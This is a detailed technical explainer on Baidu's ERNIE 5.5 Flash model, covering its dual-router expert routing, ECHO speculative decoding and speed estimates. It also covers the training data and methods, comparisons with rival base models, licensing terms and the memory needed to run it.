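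The training loss is better evidence, because it averages over a huge number of predictions. Two nearly identical runs differed in loss by at most 0.0012. The second router lowered it by 0.0057, almost five times as much, so this improvement is very probably real. It is also small, raising the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 0.6%, for instance from 50% to 50.3%. Blending the inputs lowered the loss by only another 0.0016, barely more than the difference between the two similar runs.

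Zhao and colleagues also tried other arrangements at an earlier point in training. Adding a third router brought a further reduction of 0.0006, too little to distinguish from chance. They also replaced the sum with the higher of the two scores, the product and several other combinations. Every version beat the single router by 0.0033 to 0.0045, and the differences among them could be due to chance. Having a second router therefore seems to matter more than the method of combining the scores, as long as the sigmoid comes first.

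The average correlation between scores and usefulness barely rose, from 0.1245 to 0.1346, with gains in 17 of the 24 layers. In the 20th layer it rose from 0.06 to 0.10. Baidu's release page describes the new scores as matching usefulness "noticeably better", which overstates an average increase of 0.01. If output size is a good measure of usefulness, using two routers leaves most of the original problem unsolved.

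The second router added only 0.06% to the test model's parameters, and the full method added 0.19%. In ERNIE 5.5 Flash, a router that takes all 4,096 numbers as input and scores 512 experts would have about 2.1 million weights per layer, or 88 million in total, which is 0.03% of the model.

### An independent test of several routers

Work from outside Baidu also found modest gains. In *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, Veselý and Jitaru (2026), working at the University of Groningen, tested up to 32 routers on four small tasks: two in image recognition, one predicting bicycle rentals and one predicting energy production. More routers lowered the error on three of the four, by up to about 10%, with little improvement beyond 16 routers. On the fourth, recognising house numbers, one router helped a good deal, but adding more brought no consistent gain.

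Their networks were tiny and used soft routing, in which all experts contribute to every answer in different proportions. Every expert therefore gets a training signal, so the gains can't have come from correcting the self-reinforcing mistakes that Baidu describes. Veselý and Jitaru found that with more routers, the proposals became more varied, while each router remained about as good as before. Averaging varied proposals cancels some of their individual errors. This may also be the main reason a second router helps in Baidu's models, and it would explain how the loss could fall while the correlation with usefulness barely changed.

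Two of their other results fit Baidu's design. On three of the four tasks, averaging the routers' weights worked better than taking their geometric mean, which multiplies the weights instead of adding them. Rewarding the routers for being different didn't consistently change the results, so Baidu probably lost little by relying on random starting values to make them differ.

Veselý and Jitaru conclude that the improvement probably doesn't justify adding many extra routers. This objection matters little for Baidu's model, because each of their routers is a separate multi-layer neural network about the size of an expert, while each of Baidu's is a single matrix.

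### Which version ERNIE 5.5 Flash uses

ERNIE 5.5 Flash almost certainly uses several routers but not the blended inputs. Baidu calls the design "Multi-Router Latent MoE" and describes a single projection from 4,096 to 2,048 numbers, whereas the full method needs a projection for each router. 智东西 also mentions only the routers. Neither says how many routers the model has, though the paper's default is two.

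The gain that applies to ERNIE is therefore 0.62 points, or 0.34 without GPQA, not the full method's 1.18. ERNIE has 28 times as many parameters as the model tested and trained on about 47 times as many tokens. Slight evidence suggests that the benefit lasts through longer training, as using two routers lowered the loss by 0.0045 at the earlier checkpoint and by 0.0057 at the end. ERNIE also has more experts to choose from, and each token leaves 98% of them without a training signal, compared with 97% in the test model. Even if the gain in ERNIE turned out smaller, Baidu would have lost almost nothing by adding the routers.

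## How the model predicts several tokens at once, and how fast it runs

ERNIE 5.5 Flash normally makes one pass through its 43 layers for each new token. The passes can't run in parallel because each one needs the token the previous pass produced. Baidu speeds this up by having the model guess a few tokens ahead and then check the guesses together. *ECHO* (Zhou, Shang and colleagues, 2026), short for Efficient Causal Self-Recursion, describes how the model makes these guesses. Most of the researchers belong to Baidu's ERNIE team.

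### Why one token at a time is slow

For every new token, the processor must read all the active weights from memory. Suppose the nine billion parameters that every token uses take one byte each, and the 5.3 billion in the selected experts take half a byte each. One pass then reads about 11.7 gigabytes, which takes almost three milliseconds at four terabytes per second. As with the KV cache, reading takes far longer than the arithmetic, so the processor mostly waits for data.

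If the processor handles four tokens in one pass, it can use most of those weights four times after reading them once. It already does this when it reads a prompt, because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start. **Speculative decoding** extends this to the answer. A component called the drafter, which needs little compute, predicts the next few tokens. The full model then processes those tokens in a single pass, as if they were part of the prompt, and computes its own probabilities for each position.

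The program uses these probabilities to decide which drafts to keep, following a rule that Leviathan, Kalman and Matias published in 2023. Let *q(x)* be the probability that the drafter gives to a token *x*, and *p(x)* the probability that the full model gives it:

probability of accepting a drafted token x = min(1, p(x)/q(x))

When the program rejects a draft token, it discards that token and all later draft tokens. It then draws one replacement, where the probability of drawing token x is proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

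Suppose the model is writing code and only three tokens are possible at the next position:

| Next token | Drafter (q) | Full model (p) | Drafted and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| list | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| tuple | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| set | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The drafter proposes "list" too often, so the program rejects a quarter of those proposals and writes "tuple" instead. The resulting probabilities equal the full model's. This holds for any drafter, because the chance that a token is proposed and accepted is always the smaller of *p*, its probability under the full model, and *q*, its probability under the drafter, and the replacement step adds the rest of *p*. A poor drafter therefore slows the model without making its answers worse.

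In this example, the program accepts the draft with a probability of 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. If *aᵢ* is the probability of accepting draft *i* once all earlier drafts have passed, a check of *K* drafts yields on average

E[τ] = 1 + a₁ + a₁a₂ + … + a₁a₂⋯a_K

tokens. The 1 is the token that the full model always supplies itself, either as a replacement or as the next token after the last accepted draft. With three drafts and a probability of 0.8 for each, a check yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.95 tokens.

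The first draft matters most because rejecting it also discards the other two. The average drops to 2.46 tokens if the first draft's acceptance probability falls to 0.6, but only to 2.82 if the third draft's does instead.

### Reusing the last layer

The drafter can be a separate small model, but that model has to be trained and kept in memory. DeepSeek-V3 instead attaches a module to the end of the main model, a design called multi-token prediction (MTP). The module combines the main model's final result with the next token and predicts the token after that. Baidu's earlier ERNIE 4.5 text models also support speculative decoding, using a drafter named ERNIE-MTP, according to vLLM's *ERNIE 4.5 21B A3B PT*.

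Zhou and colleagues see two drawbacks in attached modules. Learning to predict later tokens mostly improves the modules and does little for the layers that generate the answer. Each additional predicted token also requires another module in memory and another pass during training. DeepSeek-V3 has only one module, and Xiaomi found that adding more to its first MiMo model brought no improvement.

ECHO uses the model's own last layer in place of the modules:

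1. The text passes through all the layers as usual. The last layer's output, *h₁*, gives the probabilities for the next token, and the program selects one.
2. A small fusion layer *F* merges *h₁* with the list of numbers that represents the selected token.
3. The last layer *T* processes the merged list. Its new output, *h₂*, gives the probabilities for the token after that.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps for each further token.

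As a formula, with *e(xₜ)* for the list that represents the token selected from *hₜ₋₁*:

hₜ = T(F(hₜ₋₁, e(xₜ)))

The first 42 layers of ERNIE run only once, however many tokens the last layer drafts. Training multiplies the error on the later tokens by 0.3 before adding it to the total. The same layer predicts the next token and the later ones, so both errors change the weights that produce the answer.

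The drafter's fusion layer adds some parameters, although 智东西 writes that the drafter adds none. If that layer is a single matrix that turns two lists of 4,096 numbers into one of the same length, it has about 34 million weights, or 0.01% of the model.

#### How far ahead to train

Predicting three extra tokens in every training step takes a lot of compute, so Zhou and colleagues draw the number at random. Each step predicts one extra token with probability 0.6, two with 0.3 and three with 0.1. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, which is half the extra work of always predicting three. Total training compute falls by much less, because the extra predictions pass only through the last layer and the output stage.

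With these probabilities, the model trains on the first extra token in every step, the second in 40% of steps and the third in 10%. This matches their importance in speculative decoding, where the third drafted token can be used only if the first two are accepted. Predictions further ahead are also less reliable, since each builds on the previous one, and training on them too often could harm the layer they share with ordinary text generation.

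According to 智东西, Baidu pre-trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash with single-step ECHO, a simpler version in which the model always learns to predict one extra token. The single-step results therefore apply to ERNIE, while the results for random depths show what the method can do.

### What the extra predictions do for quality

Zhou and colleagues trained models with 10 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active, on 600 billion tokens. The models have 24 layers and differ only in how they learn to predict later tokens. The researchers tested them on 14 benchmarks, including four for reasoning and three for code:

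| Version | Extra tokens per training step | Mean of 14 tests | Reasoning | Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attached module | 1 | 35.22 | 48.0 | 25.6 |
| Attached modules | 3 | 35.38 | 47.0 | 26.3 |
| ECHO | 1 | 35.73 | 48.6 | 26.9 |
| ECHO, random depth | 1.5 on average | 36.34 | 49.4 | 28.0 |
| ECHO | 3 | 36.36 | 49.7 | 28.5 |

Random depth scores almost the same as full depth, 36.34 against 36.36, and adds half as much work. It scores 1.3 points higher on reasoning and 2.4 points higher on code than a single attached module.

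The paper also reports that full-depth ECHO beats three attached modules by 2.63 points on reasoning. Nearly all of this lead comes from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where full-depth ECHO scored 50.0, the version with one module scored 46.9, and the version with three modules scored only 40.2. On the other three reasoning tests, ECHO's average lead is 0.2 points. Either the extra modules seriously damaged this one ability or the three-module training run went unusually badly, and the researchers did not repeat it.

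They did repeat the comparison that matters most for ERNIE, between single-step ECHO and a single attached module. ECHO led by 0.52 points in the first run and 0.78 in the second. When they continued the first run to twice as many tokens, the lead was 0.50. ECHO also had a small advantage in code. In each run, it solved five more of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval+ than the attached module did.

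A gain of half a point is therefore fairly well established, but it is less clear that training further ahead adds to it. Random depth beat single-step ECHO by 0.61 points in one run each, though the two single-step runs differed by 0.34 with the same recipe. Baidu may have given up little by choosing the simpler version for ERNIE.

ECHO repeatedly led on the benchmarks, but its training loss for the next token was about 0.004 higher than the attached module's, so it was very slightly worse at this basic task. Zhou and colleagues argue that ECHO pushes the model towards features that stay useful for several tokens, and that this helps with whole tasks without lowering the average error on the next token. The benchmark results support this explanation, but Zhou and colleagues have no direct evidence for the mechanism.

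The researchers also fine-tuned two ECHO models and one with an attached module on chat data. The random-depth version then led by 1.61 points, with large gains in mathematics and code, but it lost its advantage on reasoning, scoring slightly lower on all four tests. This was a single run and did not include the single-step version. Still, it gives some reason to expect that ECHO's benefit survived the Preview's post-training.

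### How good the drafts are

Although ERNIE was trained to predict only one extra token, 智东西 reports that its last layer can draft several in a row. This is possible because the drafter reuses one layer and can repeat the same step any number of times. The full model also accepts these drafts more often than those of an attached module trained in the same way. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, ECHO models trained to predict up to three tokens ahead continued to gain accepted tokens at a nearly constant rate as the drafts grew to seven tokens. With three attached modules, the gains shrank with every further token. The tests used school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programs, where the next token is relatively easy to predict.

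They also compared ECHO with three drafters that other researchers designed for training after the main model is finished. EAGLE-3 drafts one token after another, as ECHO does, while DFlash and DSpark propose a whole block at once. Training them took 19 to 55 hours on 24 processors. Every drafter proposed seven tokens per check. The tests covered five predictable tasks and five open-ended ones, such as chat, summaries and SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs.

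On the open-ended tasks, ECHO had the most accepted tokens per check, and the methods ranked in the same order for writing speed. When many continuations are plausible, each further guess is more likely to be wrong, so the model discards most of a long block. ECHO also learns alongside the model from all of the pre-training text, while drafters trained afterwards learn from a much smaller collection and do worse on unfamiliar material. EAGLE-3 improved when the researchers started it from an attached module that had gone through pre-training, but it still fell short of ECHO, most of all on SWE-bench, which tests code repair in large repositories.

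Drafting in blocks can still be worthwhile on simple mathematics and code. The comparison also puts DSpark at a disadvantage, because the researchers switched off the scheduler that lets it check fewer drafts when the drafts are likely to fail. They explain that the scheduler needs calibration for each type of processor and each kind of text. When they turned it on without that calibration, it dropped no drafts and added 5% to 14% overhead to each step.

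### From accepted tokens to speed

A check that yields 2.95 tokens makes the model less than 2.95 times as fast, because drafting takes some time. In a mixture of experts, checking more tokens at once also means reading more weights, because each token goes to its own ten experts in every layer.

The assumptions used above allow a rough estimate for ERNIE. One drafted token requires reading about a gigabyte, mostly for the table that turns the last layer's output into probabilities for some 200,000 vocabulary entries. If no two tokens in a check share an expert, the amounts are:

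| Tokens drafted | Gigabytes read per check | Per token written, 80% acceptance | Per token written, 50% acceptance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 22.8 | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| 7 | 37.6 | 9.0 | 18.9 |

With 80% acceptance, three drafts would make the model about 1.5 times as fast. Seven drafts would yield more tokens per check, 4.16 on average, but the model would run slower than with three. With 50% acceptance, the model would run slightly slower with three drafts than with none. Neighbouring tokens often share some experts, so checking drafts should take somewhat less time than these estimates assume, but the best number of drafts still depends on how predictable the text is. In tests on AMD processors, vLLM (2026) also found that the effect of speculative decoding varied with the drafting method, the number of drafted tokens, the model and the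 type of work.

Drafting also helps less when a machine serves many people at once. The machine processes their tokens together, so it already uses each weight it reads for many tokens. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, and every rejected draft takes processing time that could have gone to another user's answer. Hu (2026) gives this as the reason speculative decoding fails under heavy load, and presents an Alibaba system that adjusts the drafting to the load. That system is also named ECHO, but it has no connection with Baidu's method.

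### Measured speeds

Baidu says the Preview generates more than 200 tokens per second, and 雷峰网 specifies that this is the speed for a single user on Qianfan. 雷峰网 attributes the speed to the small number of active parameters, the compressed cache, the 4-bit experts and the drafts from the last layer, but doesn't separate their effects. By the estimate above, 200 tokens per second without drafting would require reading 2.3 terabytes per second. Current hardware can do that, so the figure is plausible but is little evidence of how much ECHO contributes.

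A test by 钛媒体 seems to show a much higher speed. The journalists asked the Preview for an interactive web page with a personality quiz and got a page they liked after 136.88 seconds. They write that the task used about 46,000 tokens and that the model produced nearly 350 per second. Dividing 46,000 tokens by 136.88 seconds gives about 336 per second.

This would be the writing speed only if the model had written all 46,000 tokens. The article's Chinese verb, 调用, means "called" or "used", so the count may include text that the model only read. The journalists' request was under 200 characters, but the software around the model may have added instructions. If the model worked in several steps, the software probably sent the earlier text again at each step and counted it each time. At exactly 200 tokens per second, the model would have written about 27,400 tokens in that time, leaving 18,600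 for input.

The model may also have actually written faster than 200 tokens per second, since Baidu's figure is a minimum and web page code is fairly predictable, which helps with drafting. The 136.88 seconds presumably include some wait before the first token. The test is therefore compatible with Baidu's figure but can't confirm a speed of 336 tokens per second.

钛媒体 and 雷峰网 also timed other tasks, without giving token counts:

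| Task | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---:|
| 3D board game (five in a row) | 钛媒体 | under 2 minutes |
| 32-page industry report | 钛媒体 | under 5 minutes |
| Rhythm game, in several rounds | 雷峰网 | 7 minutes 32 seconds |
| Business board game | 钛媒体 | almost 20 minutes |
| 15-second video on art history | 钛媒体 | 40 minutes |

In tasks like these, writing takes up only part of the total time, because the model also has to wait for other software. Baidu says the model worked for one to two hours on each of its demonstration films, with a median of about 170 tool calls. That is one call every 21 to 42 seconds. At 200 tokens per second, the model could write between 4,200 and 8,500 tokens in each interval if it never had to wait. A faster model would save little time while a program is rendering images.

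Baidu has also sped up the model on the Kunlun P800, a processor from its own chip business. According to 雷峰网, the automated research system ERNIE Evolve searched for improvements for about 168 hours. In a set-up designed for quick responses, it raised generation speed to 623.6% of the starting value. For deterministic inference, in which the same input always gives the same output, it raised throughput to 133.7% of the starting value and cut the average time per token by 26%, with no loss of accuracy. The size of the sixfold increase depends on how well engineers had tuned the software beforehand, and the percentages can't be converted into tokens per second without the starting speed.

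Neither Baidu's figure nor the web-page test is an independent measurement of writing speed. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures it by timing the same model at different providers, and the differences can be large. It measured Step 3.5 Flash, another Chinese model, at 144.2 tokens per second at its developer, StepFun, and 77.1 at the cloud company SiliconFlow. Users also waited 17 seconds for the first token of the answer at StepFun and almost 28 at SiliconFlow. Because the Preview's weights are open, other companies can host it too, and their speeds may differ from Baidu's.

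At 200 tokens per second, the model is fast for an ordinary service. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a larger model, generates 78.1 tokens per second, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Services built for speed are much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* reports up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* reports more than 1,000 for a model with a trillion parameters, at three times the price of the standard version.

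## How the model was trained

Baidu pre-trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash from scratch instead of starting from an earlier ERNIE model's weights. Those weights would probably have been of little use, because ERNIE 5.5 Flash has new attention layers and a new tokenizer. Baidu had cut pre-training costs by 94% for its previous model, ERNIE 5.1, according to The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*.

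### The training data

The 33.5 trillion tokens cover many subjects and languages. According to 智东西, Baidu put the most work into the web pages, code and long documents. It extracted the web text from a large multilingual crawl and used models to filter it by several measures of quality.

Finished source code shows little about how programmers arrived at it, so Baidu added records of their work: commits (saved changes), issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed changes) and code reviews. Some of this data pairs a written requirement with the pull request that met it, or follows a change through several commits. Baidu also included automatically generated tests, and bug fixes that had passed a project's automatic checks. In these records, a short request leads to changes in several files, much as it does when a developer wants a function to accept a list.

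The long documents include natural texts that Baidu selected because later parts depend on earlier ones. Baidu made other long texts by joining real passages with distractors on similar subjects. If the distractors were unrelated, the model could find the right passage by topic alone and would learn little about telling similar passages apart. The training data also includes artificial exercises, such as questions that require a citation or an answer that combines several passages. Baidu gradually lengthened the training texts, up to 128K tokens.

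Baidu says it emphasised code repositories and long texts because the abilities a model gains from them are hard to add after pre-training. This is plausible, since post-training usually involves far less text.

### The optimiser and the number format

For each matrix of weights, training computes a gradient, which shows how the error would respond to a change in each weight. An **optimiser** turns the gradients into actual changes. A few strong patterns often dominate a gradient, and the model then learns weaker ones slowly. Baidu used **Muon**, an optimiser that evens out the patterns:

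M ← μM + G

M = UΣVᵀ

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

*G* is the gradient, *M* is a running record of past gradients, μ is the share of the old record that Muon keeps, *W* is the weights and η is the step size. The second line splits *M* into separate patterns, with their strengths in Σ, and the third leaves out the strengths. If three patterns have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, a step along *M* would move the weights a hundred times as far along the first as along the third, while Muon moves them equally far along all three. In practice, Muon approximates *UVᵀ* with a few matrix multiplications.

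The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half the computation of AdamW, the usual optimiser, to reach the same loss. Muon also keeps one running record per weight, while AdamW keeps two. At four bytes per number, this saves roughly 1.1 terabytes of memory for a model of ERNIE's size.

Muon needs a whole matrix at once, but a large training run splits the matrices across many processors, which then have to exchange the pieces. ERNIE's experts alone have about 64,500 matrices. 凤凰网科技 reports that Baidu improved the distributed version of Muon to reduce this data exchange and use memory better, but gives no figure for the improvement.

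Baidu also trained in FP8 mixed precision. Processors that support FP8 can typically do about twice as many multiplications per second in it as in BF16, but FP8 rounds numbers more coarsely. In a common version of FP8, the next value after 1 is 1.125, so a training step that changed a weight from 1 to 1.001 would be lost to rounding. Mixed precision uses FP8 for the large matrix multiplications and keeps a more precise copy of the weights to accumulate the small changes. 智东西 doesn't report how much time this saved Baidu or whether it affected quality.

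**FlashMask-4** is an attention kernel, the low-level program that carries out attention on a processor. Such a program runs fast when its working numbers fit in the small memory next to the arithmetic units, and wide heads fill that memory quickly. Baidu built FlashMask-4 for wide heads. The heads in ERNIE's HCA layers are 512 numbers wide, while the widely used FlashAttention-2 supports at most 256. The name refers to masks, the rules for which tokens may draw on which others. A full mask for a text of 128K tokens would have 17 billion entries, so the original FlashMask stores only where the blocked stretches begin and end. According to 智东西, the kernel and the improved optimiser together led to better use of memory and computation, but it again gives no figures.

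### Connections between the layers

In an ordinary model, a layer adds its result to the list of numbers it received:

x′ = x + F(x)

This direct path, called a residual connection, lets information from early layers reach later ones even if the layers between them do nothing with it. However, all the layers have to share one list. **Hyper-connections** give the model several parallel lists, or streams:

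X′ = HX + bF(aX)

Here *a* blends the streams into one input for the layer, *b* distributes the layer's output among them, and *H* mixes the streams with one another. The model learns all three.

An unrestricted *H* can make training unstable. If each layer enlarged the streams by 10%, they would be about 60 times as large after 43 layers. The constrained version, **mHC** (manifold-constrained hyper-connections), requires that *H* has no negative entries and that each row and each column adds up to one. For example, if two streams have the values 6 and 2, and each keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's, the new values are 5.6 and 2.4. Their sum stays at 8 however many layers repeat the mixing.

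*Agnes 2.5 flash base*, the model card of another large open model, gives four streams as a typical configuration. That model normalises *H* by the Sinkhorn method, which alternately rescales the rows and columns until each sums to one.

Baidu's diagram of ERNIE's architecture includes mHC. The best-known measurements of mHC come from DeepSeek, which introduced it. In a 27-billion-parameter model, mHC raised the score on the reasoning test BBH from 43.8 to 51.0 and made training 6.7% slower. The gain in ERNIE could be quite different, because ERNIE also changes the attention, the routing and the training objective.

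### The output head and the tokenizer

After the last layer, the model has a raw score for each of about 200,000 vocabulary entries and converts these scores into probabilities. Nearly all the entries are wrong at any given point, but together they can still receive a noticeable share of the probability. Developers can reduce this share by lowering the temperature, but this widens the gaps between all the scores, including those between the best candidate and other good ones.

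**MultiMax** uses different temperatures for different ranges of scores, and the model learns them during training. In its simplest form, it changes a score *s* as follows:

s′ = s + (1 − t₁)·max(b − s, 0) + (t₂ − 1)·max(s − d, 0)

With *t₁* above 1, scores below *b* fall further, and with *t₂* below 1, scores above *d* move closer together. The table shows an invented case with two good candidates, scored 10 and 9, and 200,000 bad ones, all scored −3. The MultiMax column uses b = 0, d = 8, t₁ = 2 and t₂ = 0.5.

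| Candidates | Ordinary | Temperature halved | MultiMax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best token | 55% | 88% | 60% |
| Second-best token | 20% | 12% | 36% |
| All the others together | 25% | under 0.1% | 4% |

Halving the temperature almost eliminates the bad candidates, but it also makes the second-best token much less likely. MultiMax removes most of the bad candidates and keeps both good ones. 智东西 reports that MultiMax lowered ERNIE's pre-training loss "significantly" with negligible overhead and no extra memory, but gives no figure for the reduction.

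ERNIE's **R2L (right to left) tokenizer** splits long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the right, as people do when they write thousands separators. Many tokenizers start from the left, so 8302 becomes 830 and 2, while 10250 becomes 102 and 50. The last group then stands for units in one number and for tens and units in the other. With groups formed from the right, the model can add 8302 and 1948 by adding 302 and 948, writing 250 and carrying 1 to the next group, which gives 10 and 250. When researchers inserted commas so that earlier GPT models would split numbers this way, the models' addition improved considerably. 智东西 says the design helps ERNIE with arithmetic and texts full of numbers, but gives no test result for it.

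### How the Base compared with its rivals

Baidu compared the finished Base with three other base models of similar size. 网易's *刚刚，百度开源全新预训练基模，还是主打效率的Flash* (2026), an article by the AI news outlet 机器之心, puts ERNIE ahead overall and gives the scores against DeepSeek's model in code, where the lead is largest:

| Test | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
|---|---:|---:|
| HumanEval+ | 82.3 | 69.5 |
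| LiveCodeBench | 40.1 | 31.9 |
| FullStackBench | 54.6 | 43.3 |

On HumanEval+, the difference is 21 of 164 problems, too many to put down to chance. But the original problems have been public since 2021, and copies are all over the web. LiveCodeBench uses problems from newer programming contests, so the eight-point lead there is probably better evidence. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, almost as many as Baidu used, so the amount of text can hardly explain the gap. Baidu's extra code data and the changes to the architecture are likely reasons.

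ERNIE was slightly behind on a few tests, including ChineseSimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions in Chinese. This is a little surprising for a search company, but more data for writing code does not necessarily help a model recall facts.

The other two models in the comparison were Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, which has 295 billion parameters with 21 billion active, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, which has 310 billion with 15 billion active. NetEase reports only that ERNIE led them overall. A lead over Hy3 would be notable because Hy3 uses 1.5 times as many parameters as ERNIE for each token. All these comparisons come from Baidu, and base models' scores depend a good deal on how the tester words the prompts.

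### Post-training for work with tools

The Base had no mid-training either, in which developers often continue pre-training on more specialised data. The Preview probably went through both stages. 东方财富网's *文心全新开源模型发布，游戏开发、3D建模能力出色* (2026) lists its strengths as coding, 3D modelling, knowledge work and content creation. 钛媒体 reports that in web development, Baidu worked on complicated user interfaces, the logic behind them and their connection to the server, so that pages would work as well as look good.

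Several of these tasks have visual results, which the Preview cannot see because it is a text-only model. According to 钛媒体, the model turns common visual problems in game development into tests that code can measure, and uses the results to improve the game step by step. For example, to detect a character that has sunk into the floor, a test could get coordinates from the game engine, subtract the height of the floor from the height of the character's foot, and report a fault if the result is negative. To check the camera, a program could draw a line from it to the character and test whether the line passes through a wall.

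Baidu's main example is a martial-arts game called 云岫行, which the model wrote in C++ for the game engine Unreal Engine 5.8 in 11 hours. (Baidu also adapted the model to the Unity and Godot engines.) 钛媒体 found the movement in the demonstration smooth and noticed no misplaced cameras or bodies passing through objects. Baidu chose the example, so it shows what the model can do in a good run.

The method finds only faults that someone has worked out how to measure. Positions and collisions are easy to test, but whether a walk looks natural is much harder. 钛媒体's own trials with short videos, which the model made without an external library of images, fit this pattern. The characters and scenes stayed consistent, but complicated movements and long takes still had room for improvement.

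For video work, Baidu built training environments that cover the whole process, from the idea through the script, storyboard and footage to the voice-over. A training environment is a workspace in which a model can use tools and receive a score for the result, so that training can reinforce the steps that led to good results. Training on the whole process also lets a model learn how early decisions affect later work, for instance when a scene in the script proves impossible to build.

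Baidu also mentions more than 1,000 creative "skills". In agent software, a skill is usually a small package of instructions and scripts that a model loads when they are relevant. If Baidu uses the word this way, the skills are files separate from the weights, and someone who downloads only the weights may get weaker results than in Baidu's demonstrations. The model may have learned some of the skills' contents if Baidu used them in training.

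钛媒体 says the other basis for this work is the million-token context. That context may well hold everything needed for a short film, but not necessarily for a game that takes 11 hours. At 200 tokens per second, the model would fill it in less than an hour and a half of continuous writing. A task as long as the game probably also requires notes or summaries that replace earlier text.

### Compute, hardware and methods

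The fullest press account of the training, by 智东西, describes the kinds of data but doesn't give individual sources, their proportions or the date of the newest text. Readers can't tell from it how much of the code came from public repositories, or whether the data contained problems from the tests on which the Base did well.

The account also gives no total for the computation, but a common rule of thumb allows an estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token:

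6 × 14 billion × 33.5 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

By the same rule, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and DeepSeek reported that pre-training took 2.66 million processor-hours on Nvidia H800s. At the same efficiency, ERNIE 5.5 Flash would have taken about 2.3 million hours, or some seven weeks on 2,000 processors. The true figure may well be higher, because the rule leaves out much of the computation for attention and ECHO's extra predictions. Neither 智东西 nor 凤凰网科技 names the processors, so it is unclear whether Baidu used its own Kunlun chips for any of the training.

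Less is known about the post-training. 钛媒体 describes the environments but not how Baidu scored the results or which algorithm used the scores to update the weights. The usual method for such environments is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked. Baidu used this method for ERNIE 5.0, giving that model hints on difficult tasks, and may have done the same for the Preview.

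The papers on Virtual Head Attention, the multiple routers and ECHO cover only those components, so they can't replace a technical report on how Baidu trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash itself. NetEase says NeurIPS 2026 accepted the Virtual Head Attention paper.

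## Running the model on one's own hardware

Baidu's licence lets anyone run ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview without asking or paying. The main obstacle is hardware, since even the 4-bit version needs about 200 gigabytes of memory. Renting a machine that large costs less than using the model at Baidu's prices only if the machine is busy most of the time, so many people who host the model themselves will have other reasons.

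### What the licences allow

Apache 2.0 lets anyone copy, run, change and sell the Preview's weights, or build them into a closed commercial product. The permission applies worldwide and Baidu can't withdraw it, though it could publish the final version under stricter terms. The licence also covers any Baidu patents that using the weights as released would otherwise infringe. Anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses this patent licence.

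Most of the licence's duties apply only when someone passes the weights on. That person must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed, and keep Baidu's copyright and attribution notices. They don't have to publish their changes. A company that runs the model internally, or lets customers use it over the internet without giving them the files, has none of these duties.

The licence grants no rights to Baidu's trademarks, so a company may say its product is based on ERNIE but can't present it as a Baidu product. It also excludes all warranties, including any that the weights don't infringe others' rights. If a publisher sued a company because the model had reproduced a copyrighted text, the company would have no claim against Baidu under the licence.

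The Base has separate terms, as TechNode points out, so none of this applies to it. This is a change from the previous generation. Baidu's page for an older base model, *ERNIE 4.5 VL 424B A47B Base PT*, lists the ERNIE 4.5 models under Apache 2.0.

TrustList had not read Baidu's new agreement in full. A company that wants to build on the Base should check it for the kinds of clauses found in other developers' licences. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, forbids certain uses, prescribes how products must name the model, and lets Meta end the licence after a breach. Apache 2.0 has none of these clauses. The company should also check for any terms that carry over to models trained from the Base.

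A company can avoid the question by starting from the Preview. Baidu owns both sets of weights and can license the Preview separately, even though it made the Preview from the Base. But the Preview already has behaviors from Baidu's post-training, which further training may have to undo.

### How much memory the weights need

vLLM lists 200 gigabytes for the 4-bit version (MXFP4), 347 for the 8-bit version (FP8) and 688 for the 16-bit version (BF16). With the 286 billion parameters that Baidu lists for the Base, the BF16 weights alone should take:

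286 billion × 2 bytes = 572 gigabytes

(The six billion parameters beyond the official 280 billion may be a second copy of the last layer, stored for drafting. The experts of one layer have 6.4 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3's files similarly have 685 billion parameters instead of 671 billion, because they include its drafting module.)

vLLM's 688 gigabytes are 20% more than 572. For an older ERNIE model with 28 billion parameters, which would fill 56 gigabytes, vLLM lists 67, again 20% more. The project has a memory formula for its recipes, and these numbers suggest that it takes the size of the weights and adds a fifth for working memory. If so, the weights alone take about 289 gigabytes in FP8 and 167 in MXFP4.

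The parameter counts provide a separate check on the MXFP4 figure. The format uses 4 bits per weight plus an 8-bit scale factor for every block of 32 weights, or 4.25 bits per weight in all. At that size, the 271 billion parameters in the experts take 144 gigabytes. The remaining 15 billion would take 15 gigabytes at 8 bits or 30 at 16 bits, bringing the whole model to between 159 and 174 gigabytes.

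GPUs, the processors that usually run such models, often come eight to a machine. With 80 gigabytes each, they have 640 gigabytes together:

| Version | Weights alone (estimate) | vLLM's figure | Four 80 GB GPUs (320 GB) | Eight 80 GB GPUs (640 GB) |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 167 GB | 200 GB | fits, 120 GB left | fits, 440 GB left |
| FP8 | 289 GB | 347 GB | too large by 27 GB | fits, 293 GB left |
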